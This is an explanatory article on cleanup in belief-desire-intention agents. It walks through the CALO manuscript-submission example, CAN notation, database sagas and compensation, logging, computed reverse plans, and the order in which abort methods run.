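# Aborting and suspending intentions with cleanup actions in BDI agents

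## How a BDI agent works and what it means to stop partway

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores beliefs about its surroundings, has goals, and acts by committing to plans from a library that a programmer wrote in advance. Engineers have built such agents for air traffic management, fault diagnosis on the space shuttle, telecommunications networks and simulated air combat, where conditions change while the agent is running. A change can make a goal pointless, or less urgent than another goal, when the agent is halfway through a plan. By then the agent may have sent requests, reserved resources or changed something in the outside world, and deleting the goal from memory doesn't undo any of that. One solution is to give plans cleanup code that runs when the agent aborts, suspends or resumes them.

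### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

The terms belief, desire and intention go back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and do not reduce to beliefs and desires. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) distinguishes this philosophical side of the BDI model from a logical side, which gives the terms a formal semantics, and an implementation side, where they name a program's main data structures. Stopping partway is mostly an implementation problem. In an implementation, a belief is a database entry or the value of a variable, and it can be wrong.

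*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) gives an engineering argument for having all three, using the example of a system that puts arriving aircraft in order. No single sensor reading shows the whole wind field, so the system must store what it has gathered so far as beliefs. It must also record its objectives as desires, and these may clash, such as landing one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while getting the most out of the runway. Conditions at an airport change about as fast as the system can compute. If the system recalculated its best course of action after every change, it would use up time that it needed for acting, and the wind could turn again during the calculation. If it carried every course of action through to the end, it would sometimes carry out one that no longer made sense. Rao and Georgeff therefore proposed that the system store its chosen course of action as an intention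 and reopen the choice only after a significant change.

Their scheduling agent was on trial at Sydney airport at the time. It kept to a landing sequence, even if the wind changed, until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not meet its assigned time.

In working systems, goals have largely replaced desires. Unlike desires, which may conflict or be impossible to satisfy, an agent's goals are a consistent set that it has committed to. A goal can be a state to bring about or a task to perform, and it has success and failure conditions. An intention is a goal together with the partly executed plans that serve it.

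A plan is a recipe for one goal. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of a plan that nearly all BDI systems share: a trigger, the event that makes the plan relevant; a precondition, which must hold for the agent to start the plan; and a body of actions and subgoals. When the agent reaches a subgoal in the body, it looks in the library for a matching plan and places it on top of the plan containing the subgoal. An intention is therefore, in practice, a stack of plans.

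A plan's precondition matters only when the agent chooses the plan. *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) also gives plans an in-condition, which must hold for as long as the plan runs. An earlier paper by the same group, *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008), has examples of both. A plan for getting a travel authorisation has the precondition that the responsible officer is available. If the officer goes on holiday the day after the plan is chosen, the plan continues. A plan for entering a traveller's details on a website has the in-condition that the web session is active. If the session lapses, the plan is useless, however far it has progressed.

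The agent works in a cycle of sensing, deliberating and acting. In Rao and Georgeff's version, the agent starts each cycle by reading a queue of events and listing the options they open up. It adds some of these options to its intentions, carries out an action if one is due, and collects new external events. Then it removes the goals and intentions that have succeeded, followed by those that have become impossible. Goals and intentions end only in these last two steps, which just delete entries from data structures. The loop has no step for checking what an abandoned intention has already changed in the world.

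### The manuscript example

Harland and colleagues work through the problem on an office example. Alice is a knowledge worker who wants to publish a paper at a leading conference. She has a software assistant of the kind that the CALO project developed, a multi-year research effort from which Apple's Siri evolved. She gives CALO the goal Support Manuscript Submission (SMS), and CALO adopts a plan for it, SMSPLAN, with five steps:

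1. Allocate Paper Number (APN), which the company uses for its own administration.
2. Track Writing Abstract (TWA), to follow Alice's progress on the abstract.
3. Obtain Clearance (OC) for publication.
4. Track Writing Paper (TWP), to follow her progress on the paper.
5. Handle Paper Submission (HPS), according to the company's procedures.

The steps run in this order, except that CALO can pursue the third and fourth in parallel. Its plan for Obtain Clearance has three steps. CALO sends a clearance request (SCR) with the abstract and conference details to Alice's manager, waits for a response (WFR), and confirms that the response is positive (CRP). The last step fails if the response is negative.

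Suppose now that the paper has its number, the abstract is ready, the request is with the manager, and Alice is still writing. CALO's commitments at that moment form a goal–plan tree, which *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) calls a standard abstraction of a wide range of BDI platforms. Laid out from the top, it looks like this:

- Goal: Support Manuscript Submission
  - SMSPLAN, which needs all of the following:
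    - Allocate Paper Number (done)
    - Track Writing Abstract (done)
    - Goal: Obtain Clearance
      - either OCPLAN1: send the request (done), wait for the response (under way), confirm that it is positive (not begun)
      - or OCPLAN2, for senior employees: register a clearance form
    - Goal: Track Writing Paper, in parallel with Obtain Clearance
      - TWPPLAN: follow Alice's progress (under way)
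    - Handle Paper Submission (not begun)

Goals and plans alternate at successive levels of the tree. A goal succeeds if any one of the plans under it succeeds, but a plan succeeds only if everything under it does. This determines how far a failure spreads. If OCPLAN1 fails, Obtain Clearance may still succeed through OCPLAN2. If Obtain Clearance fails, SMSPLAN cannot succeed, whatever happens to the paper.

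### Drop, fail, abort, suspend, resume

An agent drops a goal or a plan by stopping it and doing nothing more about it. Suppose Alice learns that she cannot travel to the conference, and CALO drops Support Manuscript Submission. CALO's memory is then in order, but the manager still has a pending clearance request and may spend an afternoon on the abstract before approving a paper that nobody is going to submit. The company's registry also still lists a paper number that nobody will use. None of CALO's remaining goals will lead it to notify the manager or the registry, so Alice has to remember to do it herself, even though the assistant is meant to handle such chores for her.

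Dropping a goal is sometimes harmless. CALO can drop Track Writing Paper, which only monitors Alice's progress, without further action. Harland and colleagues accept dropping a goal when it has succeeded, when it has become irrelevant, or when an emergency leaves no time for anything else. The first two cases are less safe than they look, because outside events can make a goal succeed or become irrelevant while a request made for it is still open.

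A goal or plan fails when the agent cannot carry out one of its steps. If the manager refuses clearance, for example, the confirming step fails, and OCPLAN1 fails with it. CALO looks for another plan for Obtain Clearance, but the only other one is for senior employees, and Alice is not senior, so the goal fails. SMSPLAN then fails because it needs that subgoal, and Support Manuscript Submission fails because it has no other plan. Failure starts at the lowest level at which the agent is working and moves up until it reaches a goal that still has an alternative plan.

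Aborting a goal or plan means stopping it permanently by decision and running its cleanup. The decision comes from above, whether from Alice, another agent, or CALO's own weighing of priorities, for instance when Alice also wants a new laptop and cannot pay for both it and the trip. An abort does not require that anything has gone wrong with the work; when Alice cancels the trip, the manager may have been about to approve it. *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes aborts from failures in terms of ability and need. A failure shows that the agent could not do the task, but the task is still needed, so trying again is reasonable. An abort "says nothing about the ability to perform; it merely eliminates the need". If CALO treated Alice's cancellation as a failure, it would look for another way to get her paper submitted.

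That contrast fits goals better than plans. Suppose Alice gets a promotion while the request is pending, and the company automatically clears papers by people of her new rank. The in-condition of OCPLAN1 no longer holds, so CALO aborts the plan. But Alice still needs clearance on file, so the goal stays active, and CALO turns to OCPLAN2 and registers the form. Aborting a plan therefore leaves the agent free to try an alternative, as a failure does, while aborting a goal rules out the alternatives.

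When CALO aborts the whole goal in the example, it runs two small cleanup jobs, working from the bottom of the tree upwards. It first runs Cancel Clearance Request (CCR), which belongs to OCPLAN1, to tell the manager that Alice no longer needs a decision. It then runs Cancel Paper Number (CPN), which belongs to SMSPLAN, to tell the registry that the number is obsolete. Database engineers call this kind of cleanup compensation, meaning a new action that makes up for an earlier one without restoring the exact earlier state. For example, the manager may have read the abstract already, and cancelling the request can't change that.

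Suspending a goal or plan means stopping it with the option of continuing later, again with cleanup if needed. For example, Alice may put the paper on hold for a month to do a more urgent job. Her company grants clearance only to work in progress, so CALO has to cancel the request here too, but it keeps the paper number because she still expects to use it. Resuming means continuing a suspended goal or plan after running any code that restores what it relies on. For OCPLAN1, that means sending the clearance request again. Before resuming, an agent should check whether the goal is still worth pursuing. If the travel money has gone in the meantime, CALO should abort the goal.

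Each plan can have a failure method, an abort method, a suspend method and a resume method, together called cleanup methods, and any of the four may be empty. Dropping a goal is the same as aborting it with an empty cleanup. The programmer decides what each method does, and even this one group of researchers has made different choices. In the 2007 version of the example, SMSPLAN cancels the paper number both when it fails and when CALO aborts it. In the version of Harland and colleagues, it cancels the number only on an abort. Its failure method is empty, so a refusal from the manager leaves an unused number in the registry. The researchers also leave open when an agent should abort or suspend something, and their mechanisms apply only once somebody has made that decision.

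### The notation of CAN

Most of the precise work on stopping uses CAN, a small formal language that keeps what the practical BDI systems have in common and leaves out the rest. Later researchers have gone on using it for other purposes, among them *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021). A CAN program uses these constructs:

| Written | Meaning |
|---|---|
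| `act` | carry out a basic action |
| `+b`, `−b` | add the belief b, or delete it |
| `?φ` | test whether φ follows from the beliefs; fail if it does not |
| `!e` | post the event e, for which the agent then looks up a plan |
| `P1; P2` | run P1, then P2 |
| `P1 ‖ P2` | run P1 and P2 in parallel; if either fails, the whole fails |
| `P1 ▷ P2` | try P1, and run P2 only if P1 fails |
| `Goal(φs, φf, P)` | pursue a goal by means of P until the success condition φs or the failure condition φf holds |
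| `φ :: P` | wait until φ holds, then run P |

An entry in the plan library has the form `e : c ← P`, which means that when event e occurs, the agent may run P if the precondition c holds. The program `nil` does nothing and succeeds.

The notation has changed. The 2007 and 2008 papers put the program between the two conditions in the goal construct and write the waiting guard with a single colon. Harland and colleagues write the waiting guard with a double colon and use the single colon for a guard that fails at once if its condition is false.

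Obtain Clearance, with OCPLAN1 as its program, comes out as

`OC = Goal(positive, negative, scr; responded :: nil; ?positive; +clear)`

CALO sends the request, waits until it believes that a response has come, tests whether the response was positive, and records that the paper is clear. The goal succeeds if CALO comes to believe `positive` and fails if it comes to believe `negative`. The goal above it is

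`SMS = Goal(submitted, expired, apn; twa; (OC ‖ TWP); hps)`

where `expired` is the condition under which there is no longer any point in submitting. Three library entries connect the program to the outside world. The event `!submit` makes CALO adopt SMS. The event `!cleared` adds the beliefs `responded` and `positive`, and the event `!denied` adds `responded` and `negative`.

The semantics of CAN describes an agent at any moment by a pair, its beliefs B and the program P that it has still to run, and gives rules for what one step does to the pair. In the normal run, `!submit` arrives, CALO carries out `apn` and `twa`, and the two parallel goals begin. Once it has sent the request, the program still to run is

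`((responded :: nil; ?positive; +clear) ‖ twp); hps`

if one leaves out the goal constructs around the parts, as Harland and colleagues do. In the trace from their Prolog prototype, Alice finishes the paper at step 8 while the other branch is still waiting. The manager's approval arrives at step 11, and CALO submits at step 13.

The goal construct is persistent. If its program ends, whether it succeeds or fails, and neither of the two conditions holds, the agent restarts the program. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, object that this can make an agent keep pursuing a subgoal when it could achieve the parent goal another way. Their example is a thirsty agent that waits indefinitely for a shop to restock soda when there is bottled water on the shelf. The manuscript example has a similar problem. In the informal account, a refusal makes Support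 Manuscript Submission fail, but under the rule it does not, because a refusal makes neither `submitted` nor `expired` true. CALO would restart the program, allocate a second paper number, fail at Obtain Clearance because `negative` was still among its beliefs, and repeat this process until the deadline passed.

The line of program above contains neither `apn` nor `scr` because CAN removes each step from the program as the agent completes it. The program lists only what CALO still has to do, so it doesn't include the number CALO allocated or the request it sent. The agent's beliefs may hold some trace of them if the programmer arranged for it. Sardina and Padgham's extension of CAN keeps a list of all the actions the agent has performed, but uses it to determine which outside events arrive next. None of its rules use the list when a goal ends.

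Suppose `expired` becomes true while the manager is still thinking. In a single step, the rule for a failure condition replaces the goal and the rest of its program, including the wait for the response, with a failure. The request stays on the manager's desk. Plain CAN therefore has an explicit way to end a goal early, which is to drop it.

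## Compensation, from database transactions to agent goals

Database engineers faced the problem of half-finished work before agent programmers did, and they solved it for short jobs with the transaction, a group of operations that a database treats as one. When a bank moves €100 from one account to another, the books are briefly wrong after the money leaves the first account and before it reaches the second. If both updates belong to one transaction, nobody else sees the wrong balances, and if the second update fails, the database undoes the first.

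*Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey by Colombo and Pace, lists the four properties of a database transaction, abbreviated as ACID. A transaction is atomic, meaning that it either succeeds completely or has no effect. It takes the data from one consistent state to another. It is isolated, so other transactions never read its intermediate results. It is also durable, so nothing undoes it after it commits, which is when the database accepts its result as final. To provide these properties, a database usually locks the records that a transaction uses and keeps a save point, a record of the data as it was at the start. After a failure, the database returns to the save point. This return, called a rollback, leaves no evidence of the transaction or its reversal.

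If CALO ran Alice's whole manuscript submission as one transaction, it would lock the registry of paper numbers when it allocated hers and hold the lock until she submitted, perhaps two months later. None of her colleagues could get a number in the meantime. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) described this problem for databases in general, where long-lived transactions hold on to resources and delay the shorter, more common ones. The clearance request raises a different problem, because it goes to a manager, and rolling back to a save point can't undo what the manager has read. Colombo and Pace give the example of a bookshop that can roll back an order while all the processing is on its own computers. Once it has passed the order to a shipping company, it can't roll back that company's records, let alone a van that has already left.

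### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed cutting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T1 to Tn, and called the sequence a saga. Each step is an ordinary transaction, which locks what it needs, commits and releases the locks, so other users' transactions can run between the steps. For each step Ti the programmer also writes a compensating transaction Ci. The database system guarantees that either every step completes or it runs compensating transactions to amend the partial execution. If work stops after Tj, the system will have executed, in total,

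T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

A step that was still running when the work stopped needs no compensation, because it is an ordinary transaction that the database can roll back.

The system works backwards because later steps often build on earlier ones. In the bookshop, the computer takes a book out of stock before the staff pack it. If the sale falls through, the staff have to unpack the book before the computer adds it back to the stock, and if the unpacking goes wrong, the stock figure shouldn't go up at all. Colombo and Pace describe how the system stores each step's compensation when the step finishes, then discards the stored compensations if the whole saga succeeds or runs them if a later step fails. Formal languages differ in how they handle steps that ran in parallel. In some, these steps are compensated in parallel too, in others they are compensated in the reverse of the order in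 which they happened, and in others the programmer chooses. Colombo and Pace found no ordering that researchers generally prefer.

CALO's cleanup for the manuscript also runs in reverse order, withdrawing the clearance request before cancelling the paper number. But a saga has compensations only for finished steps, because the database can roll back an unfinished one. A BDI agent attaches cleanup code to whole plans, and it usually aborts a plan partway through. No database will roll back the part already done, so the abort method has to work from whatever point the plan has reached.

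Sagas lack isolation. Suppose a saga's first step pays €100 into an empty account, and the owner sends €90 of it elsewhere before the saga ends. If a later step fails, the compensation has to withdraw €100 from an account that holds €10. Under an ACID transaction, the owner could not have spent the money until the outcome was certain. Colombo and Pace use a similar pair of transfers to explain the domino effect, in which the failure of one process causes the failure of others that have used its results.

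### A trip that costs money to cancel

Even when every compensation succeeds, it may not bring back the earlier state. Suppose Alice's paper gets in after all, and CALO arranges the trip as a saga of three steps, with these prices:

| Step | Alice pays | Compensation | Alice gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: book the flight | €600 | C1: cancel the flight | €450 |
| T2: book the hotel | €400 | C2: cancel the hotel | €300 |
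| T3: register for the conference | €500 | C3: withdraw the registration | €400 |

CALO books the flight and the hotel, then finds that the conference is full, so T3 fails without taking any money. CALO runs C2 and then C1, and both work as intended. Alice has paid €1,000 and received €750, so she has lost €250. A rollback would have restored the full amount. The fees are realistic, since airlines typically charge for cancellations, as the website Enterprise Integration Patterns notes in its discussion of compensating actions.

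Full refunds wouldn't restore the earlier state either. Alice's bank statement would show two payments and two refunds, and Colombo and Pace observe that an account with a reversed transfer in its history differs from one that was never involved. Other people may also have acted on the intermediate state. If CALO took the last seat, the airline may have turned another traveller away before CALO gave it back.

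Because compensation costs money, the order of the steps matters in a way it doesn't inside an ACID transaction. If CALO had registered first, it would have learned that the conference was full before spending anything. But if registration succeeds and the hotels turn out to be full, Alice has to pay €100 to withdraw. It therefore makes sense to put steps early if they are likely to fail or cheap to compensate, and to leave the expensive commitments until last.

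### Backward and forward recovery

Engineers distinguish between backward and forward error recovery. In backward recovery, the system returns to an earlier correct state and continues from there. This requires a record of the past, either a copy of the data or a list of the actions performed with a way to reverse each one. In forward recovery, the system corrects its current state and carries on. It can often do this without any history, if the symptom of the error is enough to determine the correction. Exception handlers in ordinary programming languages work this way. A handler runs because something went wrong in a particular block of code, and it has no record of what the program did before that unless the programmer has kept a log.

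Compensation doesn't fit neatly into either class. Colombo and Pace describe it as a form of forward recovery in one passage and as "semantic backward recovery" in another. Butler, Ferreira and Ng (2005), in *Precise Modelling of Compensating Business Transactions and its Application to BPEL*, classify compensation by what it has to achieve. They count sagas as backward recovery because a saga's compensations must undo the meaning of the forward steps, whereas their own compensations need not undo anything. For example, if a bookshop has charged a customer for a book that turns out to be out of print, it refunds the money and sends an apology, and the apology does not reverse any earlier action.

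Much of the disagreement arises because compensation works both backward and forward. The system uses a record of the past to decide which compensations are due, then performs new actions. For agents, Thangarajah and colleagues chose the forward label, citing Chessell and colleagues (2002), *Extending the concept of transaction compensation*. An agent's actions change the world outside it, so undoing them may be impossible, and trying to may cause further harm. Thangarajah and colleagues ask only that cleanup leave things stable and, where possible, recover resources. By that standard, CALO's cancellation of the trip was a success, despite the €250 cost.

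The older database literature already allowed for aborting as well as failing. Butler and colleagues cite the database researcher Jim Gray, whose definition of compensation covers changes of plan as well as errors. Alice's decision not to travel is a change of plan, and it needs the same cancellations as a failed registration would.

### Compensating part of the work

When a saga fails, the system compensates for everything it has done, which is often more than necessary. Suppose the registration goes through, but the organisers move the conference to the other side of the city. Alice needs a different hotel but still needs the flight. Cancelling the hotel alone costs her €100, while running every compensation would cost €350 and leave CALO to book the whole trip again.

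Selective compensation means running some of the stored compensations and keeping the rest for later. Butler and colleagues give a precise account of one way to do it in StAC (Structured Activity Compensation), a small formal language for business processes. In StAC, `P ÷ Q` means "run P and, once it has succeeded, store Q as its compensation". One operator, written here as `reverse`, runs the stored compensations, and another, `accept`, deletes them because nobody will need them any more. Square brackets mark a scope, and an operator inside the brackets affects only the compensations stored since the opening bracket. The change of hotel then looks like this:

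`(flight ÷ cancelFlight); [ (hotelA ÷ cancelHotelA); reverse ]; (hotelB ÷ cancelHotelB)`

The process books the flight, books hotel A, cancels hotel A and books hotel B. At the end it still has two compensations stored, which would cancel hotel B and then the flight if the whole trip had to be abandoned.

CALO needs the same kind of boundary when Alice puts her paper on hold, because it withdraws the clearance request but keeps the paper number. Each plan in a goal–plan tree already marks off a part of the work, so the tree can set these boundaries as brackets do in StAC.

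Butler and colleagues also work through an order at a company called ACME, where the amount of cleanup depends on timing. The company starts packing an order while it is still checking the customer's credit, because the check normally succeeds and waiting for it would delay nearly every order. If the check fails, the warehouse may have packed some of the items and may have booked a courier. The designer does not have to list the possible combinations. Each item has its own pair, `PackItem ÷ UnpackItem`, so the system unpacks only the items that staff had packed. It cancels the courier only if it had booked one. After that, it adds the goods back to the stock.

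Colombo and Pace's survey includes an earlier version of Butler and Ferreira's language that allows several scopes to be active at once, so a process can store two different follow-up actions for the same step. For example, a process that makes provisional bookings at several places can store each booking's confirmation in one scope and its cancellation in another. It then runs all the confirmations if every booking succeeds, or all the cancellations if one fails. Colombo and Pace know of no other notation with this feature.

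### Cleanup as a goal

Transaction systems rely on designers to write each compensation in advance. Amy Unruh, James Bailey and Kotagiri Ramamohanarao began adapting compensation to software agents in 2004, but they doubted that designers could do this for agents. An agent in a complex, changing environment may have to clean up in circumstances that nobody foresaw, and a fixed list of cancelling actions may not suit them. They therefore had the programmer specify the cleanup as a goal and let the agent work out how to achieve it when the need arose.

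In their design, each agent has a failure-handling component separate from the code for its ordinary work. As Thangarajah and colleagues describe it, the component keeps its own record of the agent's current tasks. The programmer attaches two kinds of cleanup goal to a task. A stabilization goal is to clean up immediately and locally, returning the agent to a known, stable state. A compensation goal is to make up for what the task has already done. The component also has strategy rules that determine, among other things, whether the agent should retry a failed goal.

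CALO's registration attempt has failed because the conference has no places left, and the payment page may be holding €500 on Alice's credit card. A stabilization goal would be to have that hold released, and CALO should pursue it at once, whatever it does next. If the strategy rule then calls for another attempt, CALO might ask for a place on the waiting list or look for one that a sponsor has not used. If that works, the flight and the hotel are still needed, so the component never activates their compensation goals. It activates them only if CALO decides to abort the trip, whereas in a plain saga the failure of T3 would have led straight to C2 and C1 and cost Alice €250.

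The hotel booking shows why a programmer might state cleanup as a goal rather than a fixed action. A fixed action might be "press the cancel button on the booking page". That works until the free cancellation period ends, the website goes down, or the hotel closes and hands its bookings to another. The programmer could instead write the goal "Alice has no room booked for these dates and has recovered what she can", and supply several plans for it. One plan cancels online, with the precondition that the site is available. Another sends an email. A third applies after the deadline and asks the hotel to move the booking to dates when Alice does need a room. CALO chooses among them based on its current beliefs, as it does for any other goal, and tries another if its first choice fails. The programmer can also add a fourth plan later without changing the code for booking trips.

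Thangarajah and colleagues describe the division of labour as one between what to do and how to do it. The failure-handling component determines when to respond to a failure and which cleanup goals to adopt, while the agent's plans contain the steps for achieving those goals. Programmers tend to mix the two when they write cleanup directly into a task's code. The separation also makes the component independent of how the agent is built, so it can work with agents that have no beliefs or intentions in the BDI sense.

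According to Thangarajah and colleagues, that independence requires the component to maintain data structures that track the agent's work, whereas a BDI agent's intentions already record its active goals and plans. Unruh's group specified the component's behaviour as a protocol of states and transitions, without a formal semantics like CAN's. Thangarajah and colleagues instead attached cleanup to plans. This still leaves the programmer flexibility, because an abort method can be any program, including one that posts a new goal. Cancel Clearance Request, for example, is a task for which CALO looks up a plan. Since both approaches can state cleanup as a goal, they differ mainly in where the programmer puts that goal.

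CALO can obtain clearance by writing to the manager or, for senior employees, by registering a form. If the cleanup belongs to the plan, the programmer knows exactly what to cancel but has to write a separate method for each plan. If it belongs to the goal, the single statement "no clearance is pending or on file for this paper" covers both plans and any added later. The agent must then find out whether a clearance is pending or on file, so it needs a record of what it did.

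If CALO has delegated the flight booking to another agent, it cannot cancel the flight alone and has to ask that agent to carry out the compensation. Unruh's group therefore wanted protocols for conversations about cleanup, which designers could develop separately from agents' ordinary conversations. As in the later work on abort methods, they assumed that the cleanup itself would not fail.

### Keeping a log

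An agent's intentions do not fully record what it has already done. When a plan succeeds, BDI systems remove it from the intention along with any cleanup code attached to it, much as CAN deletes completed steps. In the manuscript example, the subgoal of allocating a paper number is complete by the time Alice cancels, so CALO can no longer run any abort method attached to that subgoal's plan. The programmer has to anticipate this and put the step that cancels the number in the parent plan, which is still active.

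The group next added a log, first in Unruh, Bailey and Ramamohanarao (2006), *A Logging-Based Approach for Building More Robust Multi-agent Systems*, and then in a longer article, Unruh, Bailey and Ramamohanarao (2009), *Building more robust multi-agent systems using a log-based approach*. In the article they argue that logging is essential to robust agents and belongs in the agent's architecture, so individual programmers don't have to provide it. With a log, an agent can repair goals it has already completed as well as those it is still pursuing. CALO could look up the finished subgoal, see which number it allocated and adopt the compensation goal the programmer had declared for it.

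The article also introduces APLR, a language for specifying what an agent should do when a goal's status changes and how it can compensate for the goal's effects. Without this knowledge, the agent uses default behaviour, and its responses become more refined as the programmer gradually adds it. Unruh and colleagues implemented the approach by translating APLR declarations into plan rules like those of 3APL, an existing agent programming language in which rules can revise a plan, and extending the rules to support logging. More recent work, such as *Robust Agent Compensation* (2026), applies compensation to agents built on language models.

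### Computing the undo sequence

In all of these systems, a person still writes the compensations, or at least the goals for them, and may get them wrong. An agent with a description of what each of its actions does might work out how to reverse them itself. Researchers in automated planning, the study of how programs find a sequence of actions leading from one state to another, have examined when this is possible.

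Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, use the simple planning language STRIPS. In STRIPS a state s is the set of facts that are true. An action a has a set of preconditions, pre(a), a set of facts that it makes true, add(a), and a set that it makes false, del(a). An agent can perform a in state s if s contains every fact in pre(a), and the resulting state is

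a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The action a is *uniformly reversible* for a set of states S if there is one sequence of actions π such that, for every state s in S in which a is possible, π can be carried out in a[s] and

π[a[s]] = s

Here π is a *reverse plan* for a. Faber and colleagues trace this notion to Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008). "Uniformly" means that the same sequence must work whichever of the states the agent started from.

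Whether an action is reversible can depend on the choice of S, even in a tiny example. Faber and colleagues use a domain with one fact and two actions. Suppose the fact is that Alice has a hotel room. The action `book` has no precondition and makes the fact true. The action `cancel` requires the fact to be true and makes it false. Then `cancel` is reversible from every state in which it is possible, since Alice must have had a room beforehand and `book` gives her one again. But `book` is not reversible over all states. If Alice already had a room, booking changes nothing, and following it with `cancel` leaves her without one. No single sequence of actions can restore both possible starting states. If S contains only states in which she has no room, `cancel` is a correct reverse plan for `book`. A programmer who attaches "cancel the room" to a booking plan relies on the same restriction. If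 Alice had reserved a room herself before CALO booked, an abort could cancel her reservation.

Morak, Chrpa, Faber and Fišer (2020) established how hard it is to decide whether an action has a reverse plan, and Faber and colleagues report the results for plans whose length is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. When S contains all possible states, the question is NP-complete, which means that a program can check a proposed reverse plan quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Bounded-length planning in STRIPS has the same complexity. Checking is quick because a reverse plan that works from every state can involve only facts in the precondition of a. Any other fact might have been true or false at the start, so a plan that changed it or relied on it would fail from some starting state. Testing the plan from one starting state is therefore enough.

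When S is the set of states that satisfy some formula φ, such as "Alice has no room and the hotel is open", this shortcut no longer works. The problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ and, under the usual assumptions, is harder than the version for all states. A program has to find a sequence and then show that it works from every state satisfying φ, and there may be exponentially many such states. This difficulty matters to agent designers because most useful compensations, including `cancel`, are correct only under some condition.

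Faber and colleagues wrote programs for both versions of the problem in answer set programming, a style of logic programming suited to search problems, and in an extension of it. For the version over all states, the program picks an action, guesses a sequence to follow it, simulates the result and keeps the sequence if it leads back to the starting state. The user sets the length of the sequence and can find the shortest reverse plan by trying lengths from one upward. The plans depend only on the action descriptions, so a designer could compute them once, before an agent runs.

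An agent that needs to clean up knows which state it was in, while a designer working in advance does not. Gomes and Alferes use this knowledge in *External Transaction Logic with Automatic Compensations*. Their language divides an agent's actions into internal ones, which change its own knowledge base and can be rolled back as in a database, and external ones, which need compensation. In the original form of the language, the programmer wrote a compensation next to each external action, and nothing guaranteed that it would reverse the action's effects. Gomes and Alferes let the agent compute a compensation when it has a description of the external world. The compensation is a shortest sequence of actions that leads from the state after the external action, s2, to the state before it, s1, and it doesn't have to work for any other pair of states.

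Gomes and Alferes illustrate this with a robot that fills supermarket shelves. The robot reduces the stock figure in its own records and moves a product from the warehouse to one of the better shelves. If a later part of the job fails, the robot rolls back the stock figure and works out how to return the product to the warehouse, so no programmer has to write that step. It can then try an ordinary shelf if the product is not a premium one. For an agent that treats patients, they keep compensations written by a person, because the remedy for a bad reaction to a drug has to come from someone with medical knowledge.

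When no sequence leads back to s1, the programmer can supply a condition φ, and the agent looks for a shortest sequence to any state in which φ holds. For example, an agent that has broken a rule may be unable to return to the state before the violation but able to reach one in which it complies with every rule again. This is close to the compensation goals that Unruh's group proposed, but with a planner instead of a plan library. The shortest sequence is not necessarily the one that changes least, and Gomes and Alferes warn that if φ is too weak, the agent may end up in a state very different from the one the programmer had in mind.

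They also prove that an agent can always repair a partial execution if its program contains no handwritten compensations and every external action it may have to repair has a reverse plan that works from all states. The proof assumes that only the agent's own actions change the external world. This assumption can fail in a real supermarket, where a customer may take the product off the shelf before the robot comes back for it.

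Money also complicates computed reversal. Cancelling Alice's flight doesn't strictly reverse the booking, because her bank balance is €150 lower than it was. A planner that includes the balance in its states will find the booking irreversible, while one that leaves it out will find a reverse plan but ignore the loss. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) treat the expense as a cost of the reverse plan and ask whether the agent can undo an action within a given budget. They also allow an action to have several possible outcomes.

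Canonaco and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. When the agent tries to add an item to the cart, it may succeed, or the item may become unavailable first. Either way, the agent can get back to where it was with one action, so undoing the step costs at most 1. Getting back to a full cart after placing an order costs more. If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches and adds the item again, at a cost of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent must return the item instead of cancelling, and the cost is 12. These costs assume that adding the item works the first time. The item could become unavailable any number of times, so no finite budget covers the worst case, although the agent will eventually succeed if every possible outcome keeps recurring. Canonaco and colleagues suggest using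 such budgets to decide how much an agent may do by itself. For example, it can fill the cart freely but may need a person's approval before it places the order.

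## Aborting a goal or plan: which cleanup runs, and in what order

A saga stores its compensations in a single list, which the system runs in reverse order. Aborting is usually more complicated for a BDI agent because it has a tree of plans, some of them running in parallel, and each half-finished plan may have its own abort method. In 2007, Thangarajah and colleagues worked out which abort methods the agent should run and in what order. They defined this behaviour as a translation into CAN, so a compiler can add it to an ordinary agent program.

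### When to abort

An outside event can achieve a goal while the agent is still working on it. Suppose Alice's company changes its policy, and employees of her seniority now have clearance for all their papers. Obtain Clearance has succeeded, but CALO's plan is still waiting for the manager to reply. CALO should abort the plan, and the abort method sends the manager a message that Alice no longer needs a decision. An outside event can also make a goal impossible, for instance if the organisers cancel the conference. The same abort method runs in both cases, so it has to check what happened if they need different cleanup.

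A failure in one parallel branch can also require aborting another. CALO tracks Alice's writing while it waits for clearance. If she finds a fatal flaw in her results and tells CALO that she can't finish by the deadline, Track Writing Paper fails. SMSPLAN needs both branches, so it can no longer succeed, and the manager has no reason to read the abstract. CALO should therefore abort Obtain Clearance, although nothing has gone wrong in that branch. According to Thangarajah and colleagues, agent systems of the time commonly let the other branch run to completion or dropped it without cleanup.

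The remaining reason for an abort is a change in priorities, as when Alice asks for a new laptop and can't pay for both it and the conference. CALO then has to compare the two goals, and the comparison should include the cost of the abort. Thangarajah and colleagues left this for future work, but they suggested that an agent should be more committed to a goal if it is expensive to abort. Cancelling the conference trip costs nothing before CALO has booked anything and €350 once it has booked everything, so the case for buying the laptop instead is weaker after the bookings.

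An agent can recognise a settled goal from its beliefs and a failed branch from its own program, and the 2007 semantics starts the abort automatically in both cases. The semantics has no rule for weighing priorities, so when an abort depends on them, a person or another part of the agent has to decide on it and order it.

### The two procedures

To abort a plan, the agent takes these steps:

1. It aborts every subgoal that the plan started and that is still running. These subgoals are the plan's active children.
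2. When the plan has no active children left, it runs the plan's abort method.
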